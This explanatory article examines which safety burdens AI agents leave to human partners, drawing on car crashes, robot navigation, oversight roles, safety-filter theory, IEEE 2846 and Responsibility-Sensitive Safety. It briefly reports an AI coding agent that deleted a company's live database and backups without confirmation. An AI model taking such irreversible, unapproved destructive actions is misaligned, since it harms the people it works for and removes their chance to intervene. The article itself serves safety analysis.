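# Which safety burdens an AI agent may leave to its human partners

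## How an AI agent comes to depend on people for safety

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions in the physical or digital world. The term has no agreed definition, as Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and this broad one includes driver-assistance systems and factory robots as well as language models that write code and run commands. Many of these systems avoid causing harm only if a person brakes, steps back, reads a prompt or presses stop. That person is the agent's human partner, who may be a supervisor, a user, a co-worker or just another person on the road. A party's safety burden is its share of the work of preventing a given harm. Anyone who designs, buys or regulates an agent has to decide how much of this work people can take on.

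### Three hazards

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into the back of a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a Texas interstate, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was doing about 75 mph in BlueCruise, a hands-free mode in which Ford's system handles steering and speed and the driver has to handle everything else. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

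The Honda was clearly visible for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Assuming a firm stop at 0.7 g on a dry road, a car at that speed needs roughly 270 feet to stop, so the driver had to brake about two and a half seconds before impact. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking back at the road. The driver could therefore have looked away for about seven seconds and still stopped in time, provided he then looked up and recognized that the Honda was not moving.

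The driver did not brake. The car's driver monitor warned him about looking away 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds, and he looked ahead for at most about one of the last five seconds. The car did not brake either. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridge supports for stopped cars, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Safety burdens commonly fall on people in this way, when engineers find something the machine cannot do reliably and leave it to the nearest person.

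Twelve seconds is a long time to react, but many drivers get at least several seconds. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 109 frontal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The hazard had been visible for five seconds or more in 59 of them and for under two seconds in only eight, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who used the time to avoid one.

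Suppose a robot arm is swinging at one metre per second towards a worker's hand 30 centimetres away. It will hit her hand in 0.3 seconds. A stop button is no use to her, because even a person waiting for a known signal needs about 0.2 seconds just to start moving, and she is reaching for a part rather than waiting for a signal.

The third hazard is digital. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that the command ran without human confirmation.

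| | Car nearing a stopped vehicle | Robot arm nearing a hand | Coding agent about to delete a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The vehicle ahead | The arm, perhaps from the corner of an eye | One command among many |
| Understand | The vehicle is stationary and the car may not slow for it | The arm's path crosses the hand | The command hits live data, and the backups too |
| Decide | Brake or change lanes | Pull back, and which way | Refuse or cancel |
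| Do | Press the pedal or turn the wheel | Move the hand | Halt the agent before it sends the command |
| Time | About 12 seconds in San Antonio | About 0.3 seconds in the example above | Nine seconds at most at PocketOS, with no prompt |

A person who fails at any one row fails altogether. The "understand" row is easy to underrate because it requires understanding the machine as well as the world. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Software users have the same trouble. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role when working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

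### Four kinds of dependence

The driver, the factory worker and the founder of PocketOS have quite different relationships with the machine. An agent can depend on a supervisor to intervene, on someone acting alongside it to take ordinary care, on a principal to give complete and truthful instructions, or on developers and deployers to run safeguards. A precaution that is reasonable to expect from one of these parties may be absurd to expect from another.

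A supervisor has taken on the job of watching the agent and has controls for stopping it, but those controls can also do damage. An agent that lets a person override it therefore depends on that person to avoid mistakes as well as to stay vigilant. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software by pushing the accelerator to full, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

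Fellow actors, such as other drivers, pedestrians, or a worker beside a robot arm, have not agreed to any role in the agent's operation. The agent relies on them only to take ordinary care of themselves and others. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) sensibly aims to assume as little as possible about the person while still covering everything a responsible person might do. One such minimal assumption is that the other party will at least consider slowing down.

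Robotics researchers have also tried to measure how parties share responsibility for safety. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) builds on a definition of responsibility as each party's willingness to depart from its preferred action to keep the interaction safe. If two cars merge and one slows from 60 mph to 50 while the other keeps its speed, the first has taken on most of the responsibility. The method outputs a probability distribution over possible divisions of responsibility instead of a single split, because the same person may yield in one situation and not in another.

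When an agent depends on its principal, the person whose instructions it follows, the corrective action may be as simple as mentioning a fact. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a child asking a chatbot for help with preparing food. If the chatbot recommends putting the food in a bowl, the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, probably without knowing that the material matters. A safer chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start, so the child wouldn't need to know. A coding agent similarly depends on its user when the user says that a database is only a test copy. If the user is wrong, the agent causes harm even when it follows the instruction carefully.

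Safeguards depend on people who may be absent when harm threatens. Baum and Laux, writing about human oversight, distinguish the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. Either may run backups, limit an agent's permissions or fit automatic brakes. An engineer's reaction time hardly matters for these safeguards, because they were either set up weeks earlier or never set up. PocketOS had backups, but one command wiped them. Its founder blamed "systemic failures" at the AI and infrastructure companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

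Real accidents combine these. In San Antonio, the supervisor was looking at a navigation screen. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver, a fellow actor on the road, probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the legal limit. The automatic emergency braking never activated, and Ford told investigators it would not have expected the current generation of the technology to react in such conditions.

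In a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, the driver filled two of the roles: the principal who chose the speed and the supervisor. She was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when the car hit a stopped vehicle, and two people died. The sight line was at least 524 feet, which gave her about 5 seconds to intervene as supervisor, compared with 7.9 at the speed limit. She was also impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, so the extra time might not have saved anyone.

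### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of AI oversight usually classify arrangements by whether a human is "in the loop", a phrase used very loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer, causal test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

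If an AI agent asks for approval before deleting a file and the person is away, it waits. If it instead announces that it will delete the file in ten seconds unless someone objects, it goes ahead, though the two messages can look nearly identical on a screen. A human is out of the loop when nobody can affect the action in time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which acts too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person could still adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

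A single car might ask its driver to confirm each lane change, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency without asking. So "human in the loop" is a poor description of a whole product, and anyone assessing an agent has to assess each action separately. People were in effect out of the loop for the deletion at PocketOS. Someone reading the logs the next day could change what the agent did next time, but it was too late to stop the deletion.

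Overseers also need more than the right position. Baum and Laux insist that effective oversight requires people with the capacity, information and authority to intervene. An overseer who clicks "approve" without reading lets everything through.

SAE International, an engineering body, grades how driving is divided between the car's system and the driver on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, which includes BlueCruise and Autopilot, the system steers and controls speed while the driver constantly watches the road. At level 3, the system also watches the road, but the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4, the driver doesn't need to take over within the system's operational design domain, the conditions under which its maker claims it is safe. Level 5 has no such restriction.

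A description of who has which safety job does not guarantee that anyone will do it. Condon reports that Tesla renamed its system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after complaints that the old name was misleading, since drivers must be ready to take over at any time. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. Tesla also plans to sell a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so its designers cannot rely on the people inside to brake with a pedal.

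### Roles before blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people tend to switch between them when arguing about AI accidents. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt four senses from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility means having been one of what may be many causes of an event. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a driver's duty to watch the road. Legal responsibility means being liable to be punished or to pay compensation. Moral responsibility means being answerable for what happened, and possibly deserving blame.

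A driver can help to cause a death without deserving blame for it, and an engineer can hold a safety role without being liable when things go wrong. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks, but it cannot owe legal or moral duties. Moving a burden from the driver to the car therefore gives the car a task and leaves people with the duty to make sure the car does it.

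Which burdens an agent may leave to people depends mostly on their roles, which somebody assigns before any harm occurs. Liability and blame come later and often fall too heavily on the nearest human. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. They cite instantly taking over an automated car as a role nobody can realistically perform.

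The San Antonio driver's role does fairly well on this test. The driver had twelve seconds, which made the role achievable, and Ford's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times. The manual was less clear about why, because it did not specifically state that above 65 mph the cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles. The NTSB found evidence that this driver understood the system's functions and limitations, so the omission may have made no difference to him, but it could matter to another buyer. The test does not apply to the PocketOS case, because no one had the role of approving the deletion.

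A person's role can also get harder without anyone changing its description. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, map who must do what and what each person needs from the others, then check every task for faults such as "missing", "late" or "overloaded". They apply this method to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of the woman and lost the information about her path each time, so it could not give a timely warning. Uber had deactivated the automated braking system and did little to monitor whether its safety driver was paying attention. The driver was distracted, but each of these shortfalls had added to what she needed to do.

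The paper acknowledges that its map was built from the accident findings, so the map does not prove that the method would have caught the problems beforehand. The paper also leaves out the pedestrian, reasoning that she had no task in the system, though it concedes that other road users arguably bear some responsibility. That omission is serious for an agent that counts on other actors to take care.

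### Why neither extreme works

An agent that depended on nobody else for safety would be too cautious to do many ordinary tasks. On a two-lane road, oncoming cars pass a metre or two away, and any of them could swerve across the line with less than a second's warning. A car that had to stay safe whatever the other drivers did could not use the road at all. A coding agent built on the same principle would refuse every deletion, since the user might be mistaken. Bajcsy and Fisac note that rigidly pessimistic assumptions have often made automated systems overly conservative, even in normal interactions.

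The same paper calls for safety under "any conceivable human behavior", but only within an operational design domain, which can set bounds on behaviour as well as on roads and weather. Without such bounds, the requirement could lead to that kind of paralysis. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, engineers state limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply, and then guarantee safety against anything within those limits. Designers have to make some assumption about people, and can choose only whether to write it down.

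The opposite mistake is to rely on everybody. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, calls one version of this "kick the can". Organisations push responsibility onto operators and users, and rely on workers' professional judgement instead of analysing whether the technology suits the job. Every party can then point to another safeguard, but nobody has checked that the last one works. In San Antonio, Ford and the driver had each relied on the other to deal with stopped cars when travelling at motorway speed.

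## Stating what the agent expects people to do

Instructions like "watch the road", as in Ford's manual, or "check the output" give a person a duty but leave out what they will see, what they should do about it and how soon. Without those details, nobody can test whether people perform the duty.

An assumption about human behaviour is a stated expectation that people will or will not act in a certain way in a certain situation. To be useful, it has to be specific enough that somebody could find out if it is false.

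Take an AI agent that shops with its user's money. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use a shopping agent as an example, and count it as a failure if the user's bank balance drops below their monthly cost of living. The developer's vague assumption might be that "the user will check big purchases". Here is a version that a tester could refute, with invented numbers:

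| Part of the assumption | Shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Triggering situation | The agent is about to place an order that would leave the user without enough to live on this month |
| Cue | A phone notification showing the price, the balance afterwards and the shortfall |
| Expected action | The user refuses, unless they have other money to cover it |
| Deadline | 24 hours, during which the agent holds the order |
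| Required reliability | Users wrongly approve at most 5% of such orders |
| Evidence | A trial in which testers slip unaffordable orders in among ordinary ones |
| Otherwise | If the user doesn't answer in time, the agent drops the order and tells them |

The 5% needs a basis, such as the number of unaffordable orders the company will accept each month. Suppose the service handles 200,000 orders a month and one in a thousand, or 200, is unaffordable. If the company will accept ten of those, users can wrongly approve ten of the 200, or 5%.

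The trial can be fairly small. If 59 users each get one planted order and nobody approves it, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong approvals is below 5%, because at a 5% rate all 59 would answer correctly less than 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 59 is about 0.048). If one user wrongly approves, the company needs a trial of 93 users to reach the same conclusion. This only works if the trial resembles ordinary use, in which nearly every notification is harmless and people get used to tapping "yes".

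Writing the assumption out also exposes gaps. The last row covers a user who ignores the notification, but not one who approves the order without reading it. The first row depends on what the agent knows, because an agent that can't see that the rent is due tomorrow will never send the notification.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case using a pedestrian crossing. A developer might reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child might step out away from the marked crossing, believing they have right of way. If developers leave the assumption about adults implicit in the software, nobody has a reason to ask about children. Salem and colleagues found that documenting assumptions explicitly helped expose such gaps, though they tried it on only two example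 scenarios.

### A game against the worst allowable person

The table covers one prompt and one response. In a longer exchange, what the person does next depends on what the agent just did, and an action that looks harmless now can make harm unavoidable a few steps later. Bajcsy and Fisac address this with a method from control engineering. They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, and treat those needs as hard constraints that the AI may not violate to be more helpful.

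Their formalism starts with the AI's internal state, $z$, its current representation of the whole interaction. For a chatbot, $z$ can be an encoding of the conversation so far. The state changes when the AI acts, the person acts or new information arrives. The AI's world model is the rule for how the state changes.

The predictive action bound is the set of actions that the AI treats as allowable for the person in state $z$. The widest bound contains everything the person could do, which is a worst-case assumption. Designers can narrow it towards normal conduct, for example by excluding harmful actions that the person would take knowing the consequences. Because the bound depends on $z$, it can change during a conversation as the AI learns what the person knows.

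The bound is the human part of the operational design domain. For the shopping agent, the domain might cover adults who have notifications switched on and keep their money in one account that the agent can see. A user who opens a second account has left the domain, and neither the user nor the agent may notice.

The failure set contains the AI's internal states in which, as far as the AI can tell, the person may have come to harm. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision directly, but a chatbot may not detect that it has humiliated someone. A person can therefore be harmed while the AI's state stays outside its failure set.

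With these pieces in place, Bajcsy and Fisac set up a game between the AI and a virtual adversary. The adversary chooses the person's actions and tries to steer the interaction into the failure set, but it can only choose actions within the bound. A safety margin, $\ell(z)$, measures how far a state is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. From a starting state $z_0$, the value of the game is

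$$V(z_0) = \max_{\text{AI's policy}} \; \min_{\text{person's policy}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. It starts with the closest the interaction ever comes to failure. The adversary makes that as bad as it can, and the AI picks the policy with the best worst case. If the value is zero or more, the AI can avoid failure indefinitely, whatever the person does within the bound. If the value is negative, no policy can guarantee that.

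An AI that spent all its time playing this game would be safe but probably useless. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose a safety filter, which lets the AI do its task and overrides it only when necessary. The filter has a fallback policy that aims only to avoid catastrophe, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after each proposed action, and an intervention rule that lets the action through or replaces it.

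They prove that if the monitor rates the starting state as safe under the fallback policy, the filtered system never enters the failure set, for any task policy and any human behaviour within the bound. This holds because, at each step, the filter allows only actions that leave the fallback working, so the fallback can take over if the next proposed action would break it.

The theorem holds for any task policy, even a badly trained model that constantly proposes dangerous actions. It also holds for any fallback policy, however crude, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether the fallback will work. A crude fallback just makes the filter intervene more often.

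### The microwave bowl, worked through

In Bajcsy and Fisac's microwave example, the internal state is the conversation between the child and the chatbot, which doesn't reveal what kinds of bowl are in the kitchen. The failure set includes any state in which a metal bowl may be in a running microwave. The chatbot's task policy proposes "take a bowl", and the monitor has to decide whether to allow it.

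The answer depends almost entirely on the bound:

| What the AI assumes the child may do | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl, not a metal one" |
|---|---|---|
| Anything physically possible | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Follow instructions, but not know that metal is dangerous | Unsafe | Safe |
| Avoid metal without any warning | Safe | Safe |

In the middle row, the adversary has the child take a metal bowl, put it in the microwave and press start before sending another message. The chatbot gets no further turn to prevent this, so the monitor rejects "take a bowl" and the filter substitutes the more specific advice. If the child always reported back before pressing start, the chatbot could ask about the bowl then, and the monitor would accept the original message.

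The theorem guarantees nothing under the top row, even though that row looks like the most careful choice. A child who might do anything might microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot writes, even if it writes nothing, so no starting state is safe and the theorem's premise is false.

The bottom row has the opposite problem. The vaguer message passes, but a real child who doesn't know about metal starts a fire. The theorem still holds because this child was outside the bound.

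So the useful guarantee depends on the middle row's assumption that a child who gets the specific instruction will follow it. The template can include this assumption, and a tester could check it with a few dozen children, a cupboard of mixed bowls and no working microwave. The tester may well find that many children don't know what "microwave-safe" means.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if people behave within the assumed set and the world model is correct. If the chatbot's model treats gold-rimmed china as microwave-safe, the filter will let through advice that causes sparks, and the monitor will not detect a problem.

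*When World Models Lie* (2026) explains how errors of this kind spread. When a filter learns from a model's predicted futures, the model's mistakes carry over into the filter's estimate of what is safe. The paper proposes comparing the model's predictions with what then happened, and making the filter more cautious as the errors grow. That is sensible, but the filter becomes more cautious only after the model has been visibly wrong, which may be too late if the first error is the dangerous one.

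Bajcsy and Fisac accept that learned systems will probably be limited to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. These still allow for very rare disasters, unlike a hard guarantee, which rules out failure as long as its assumptions hold.

Bajcsy and Fisac still favour pessimistic predictions about people. An AI is always uncertain about what someone knows and intends, and a filter that guards against every allowable behaviour doesn't need to work out which one is most likely. They argue that such predictions are harder to exploit for manipulation, and that considering unlikely behaviour helps protect people who don't fit the dominant patterns in the training data.

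The last argument depends on how good the bound is. One suggested way to build the bound is to prompt a language model for many hypothetical human responses. Such a sample will tend to miss rare responses, so it could easily leave out the same unusual people.

Pessimism also makes an agent much less useful, and a pessimistic filter doesn't guarantee safety in practice. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) modelled a car meeting a pedestrian who is crossing the road. A learned filter that considered only physical positions and movements kept the car safe in 77.7% of runs and let it finish its task in only 37.6%. A filter that also tracked the car's beliefs about the pedestrian did better on both measures. However, the simulated pedestrian learned to behave deceptively, which kept the car almost completely unsure of what the pedestrian would do.

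Pandya and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built filters for language-model agents and tested them in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. The filters recognized unsafe situations more reliably than guardrails that only flag and block outputs, with no loss of task performance. However, the main equations don't include a virtual adversary. In the driver-assistance case, the AI gives advice and a person steers, and the training objective averages over what happens next instead of assuming the worst allowable response. The results therefore depend on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

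### How the car industry writes its assumptions down

Carmakers can agree on what to expect from other road users, even though they can't train them or send them notifications. In April 2022 the engineering body IEEE published a standard for this, IEEE 2846-2022, with a minimum list of assumptions that developers of automated cars must consider. The list is limited to "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defined in an overview of the standard as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

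The standard goes through common situations, such as following another car, driving alongside a pedestrian or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each type of road user, it identifies the physical properties that matter and puts a bound on each. The properties are:

- speed, acceleration and braking, both along the road and sideways
- heading, and how quickly it changes
- sideways drift within a lane
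- response time.

When an automated car follows another vehicle, the standard needs only one assumption, that the vehicle in front will brake no harder than some maximum. This limits how dangerous the other driver is assumed to be, but does not rely on them to do anything helpful. When there is also a vehicle behind, the standard includes assumptions about its driver's maximum response time and minimum level of braking. Those two assumptions rely on the driver to act, so they leave the driver with part of the safety burden. They are also riskier. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), which covers what a remotely driven car should do if it loses its connection, warns against assuming that every driver will brake as hard as possible in an emergency, or brake at all.

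The bounds in IEEE 2846 are symbols without set values. Jack Weast, who chaired the working group, said in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* that regulators should choose the numbers, as they choose speed limits.

In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) set bounds on road users' behavior using almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen. They took the most extreme value they observed in each situation. For a car with another car behind it, the hardest braking in 328 cases was about 2.0 m/s². A firm stop on a dry road is about 7 m/s², so the footage apparently included no emergency stops of this kind. An automated car that assumed the driver ahead would never brake harder than 2.0 m/s² could hit a driver who made one.

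Regulators have picked much higher numbers. A German rule, which IEEE cites as a precedent, lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping includes a driver model that assumes 7 m/s² for the other vehicle, according to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From 50 km/h, a car takes about 48 metres to stop at 2.0 m/s², 14 metres at 7 and just under 10 metres at 10. The car behind has to leave a bigger gap when the car in front can stop in a shorter distance.

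Automated cars would drive too cautiously if they assumed that other road users might do the worst that is physically possible. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) gives the example of a race car that can brake at 4 g and so stop from 50 km/h in about two and a half metres. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Weast said that perfect safety would mean driving at 5 mph or slower, or not at all.

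Any figure below the physical maximum will sometimes be wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that better tyres, upgraded brakes and even a driver's leg strength can take a car past the assumed limit. Whoever picks the figure decides how often it may be wrong. According to IEEE (2026), the working group's eight voting members as of May 2026 were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attended occasionally as observers. These companies have a commercial reason to prefer narrow bounds, which let their cars drive less cautiously, so Weast was right to want regulators to choose them.

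Putting a number on the assumption makes it testable. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) turns the braking limit into a contract under which the automated car will keep the distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, as long as the car in front never brakes harder than the limit. If a tester finds a run in which the automated car gets too close even though the car in front stayed within the limit, the automated car has a fault. If the car in front braked harder than the limit, the fault may lie in the assumption.

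IEEE has since extended the standard twice. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, came out in May 2026 and covers more situations and types of road user. According to the project description in IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, these situations include merging lanes and lane changes, and the amendment does not prescribe how an automated car should behave in them. In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, with methods for finding values for the assumptions, updating them as a situation unfolds and checking them against the developer's performance goals. The guide leaves developers to apply these methods themselves.

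IEEE 2846 covers the template's triggering situation and expected behaviour well, and also its deadline, through response time. It is weak on reliability, because "credible or measurable" could mean once a day or once a decade. It also leaves open what the car should do when somebody exceeds a bound. According to IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, errors in perception and prediction are out of scope, so the standard addresses the part of Bajcsy and Fisac's guarantee that concerns people but not the part that concerns the world model.

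Shared assumptions don't make cars safe with each other either. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) notes that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for testing conformity and doesn't guarantee that two conforming vehicles will interact safely. The paper illustrates the general problem with points on a plane, where two points count as safe together if they are within a set distance, say one metre. A regulator publishes a reference point, and two developers each place a point one metre from it, on opposite sides. Both points pass the test against the reference, but they are two metres apart and so not safe together.

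## How much care to expect from other road users

IEEE 2846 does not set values for its bounds, so someone still has to decide how careful an automated car may assume other people to be. A developer can assume the worst, adopt a fixed rule of reasonable conduct, or learn from recorded traffic how much care people take. Each choice leaves other road users with a different share of the safety burden.

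### The freezing robot

A robot cannot move through a crowd if it must avoid every place a pedestrian could reach. Suppose pedestrians walk at up to 1.5 m/s and may turn at any moment. Two seconds from now, each could be anywhere within a three-metre radius, an area of about 28 square metres. Even with only one person for every ten square metres, these areas cover nearly the whole floor.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the robot's planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

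Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction isn't enough to keep a robot from getting stuck. A robot that knew exactly where everyone was going to walk would still get stuck in front of people walking shoulder to shoulder, because the forecast contains no gap, even though real people would make one. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes the problem to both overcautious predictions and the lack of any model of cooperation. So the robot needs to make assumptions about how people will respond to it as well as where they are heading.

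Trautman compared ways of steering a robot through a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner that expected people to make room did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately and expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

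Not relying on people therefore made the robot more dangerous as well as slower, at least in that room, where Caltech's diners may be unusually patient with robots.

Some robots can manage without pedestrians' help. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that predicts where pedestrians are likely to box the robot in and make it freeze, and steers around that area without assuming that they will cooperate. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely. A delivery robot on a quiet pavement can therefore rely less on pedestrians than a robot in a railway station at rush hour.

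### A fixed rule for following another car

A car that assumed the worst of other road users could not use the road, so researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye looked for a less demanding rule. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses one interpretation of that duty in formulas.

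The simplest formula gives the safe distance for following another car. It assumes that:

- the front car may brake at any moment, but no harder than $b_{\text{front}}$
- the rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, and may be accelerating at up to $a$ until then
- the rear car then brakes at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until it stops.

During the response time, the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. Stopping from that speed takes a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / 2b_{\text{rear}}$. Meanwhile the front car travels $v_f^2 / 2b_{\text{front}}$ before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

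$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, works through the derivation in more detail and corrects a small error in the original.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The required gap in metres is

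$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4$$

If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would grow to 65.4 metres. The assumption about the front driver therefore shortens the gap by 25 metres, which is the front car's braking distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,590 |
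| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | about 1,430 |
| Stops dead | 65.4 m | about 1,020 |

The last column is calculated for cars that are all five metres long and keep exactly the minimum gap. Assuming the worst would reduce the road's capacity by more than a third.

If the rear car allows for the front driver braking at 8 m/s² and that driver brakes at 10, the reduced gap is five metres too short. A rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² will then hit the front car at about 23 km/h. It could avoid the crash by braking at just over 4.4 m/s², which is easy on a dry road. Assuming weak braking by the agent therefore partly makes up for underestimating the other driver's braking, though on ice the agent may be unable to brake any harder.

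Under RSS, a car whose gap falls below the minimum must start to brake within the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm that no collisions occur. But no proof can show that real drivers will keep their braking below 8 m/s².

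The assumption about braking doesn't help when the car ahead has already stopped, as in San Antonio. At 75 mph, the parameters above require a gap of about 166 metres (545 feet). The Honda was visible from more than twice as far away, so a car following RSS would have had room to stop. But RSS covers only decisions and assumes that the car has recognized the obstacle.

### What the rule leaves to other people

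RSS leaves nearly all the work of keeping a safe distance to the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues decided against also requiring the front driver to speed up when a car approaches fast from behind, because the front driver may need to brake for a third car at the same moment.

In other situations, the rule leaves other drivers with more to do. A car waiting at a stop sign may pull out as long as the approaching driver has room to stop, even though that driver has priority and may have to brake. The paper also allows a car changing lanes to sometimes make other drivers adjust, because in dense traffic it would otherwise never find a gap.

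*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as allowing vehicles to drive assertively but not aggressively. The line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS still relies on that judgement, but expresses it as a few numbers that a regulator can inspect and change.

Proving safety from driving experience alone would take far too long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes no more than one fatal accident per billion hours. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

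RSS also covers drivers who fail to do their part. If a car can avoid an accident without causing another, it must. When a neighbouring car drifts into the automated car's lane, the automated car assumes that the neighbour will continue in the same way, and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision without breaking its duties to anybody else. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of swerving into the next lane when an object suddenly appears, even if that breaks the rules about lane lines. Sometimes no such manoeuvre exists, so the rule requires the car to try to avoid a collision but can't guarantee that it will succeed.

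The parameters can differ between wet and dry roads, and between human and robotic drivers. But they don't capture the informal habits that determine who lets whom in at a crowded junction. Researchers have turned to data to capture those habits, usually using a tool called a control barrier function.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives every situation a safety score, $h$, which is positive when things are safe and zero at the edge of danger. An agent may let the score fall, but only at a limited speed:

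$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose $h$ is the distance between two cars beyond some minimum, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. With 20 metres to spare, the gap may shrink at up to 10 m/s. With 4 metres to spare, it may shrink at only 2 m/s, and with nothing to spare it must not shrink at all. A car that obeys this limit approaches the minimum distance more and more slowly and never crosses it. Engineers have to define $h$ so that the car's brakes can keep it within the limit, since no car can slow from 10 m/s to almost nothing in half a metre.

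A safety filter can enforce this limit by replacing any action that would break it with the closest one that respects it.

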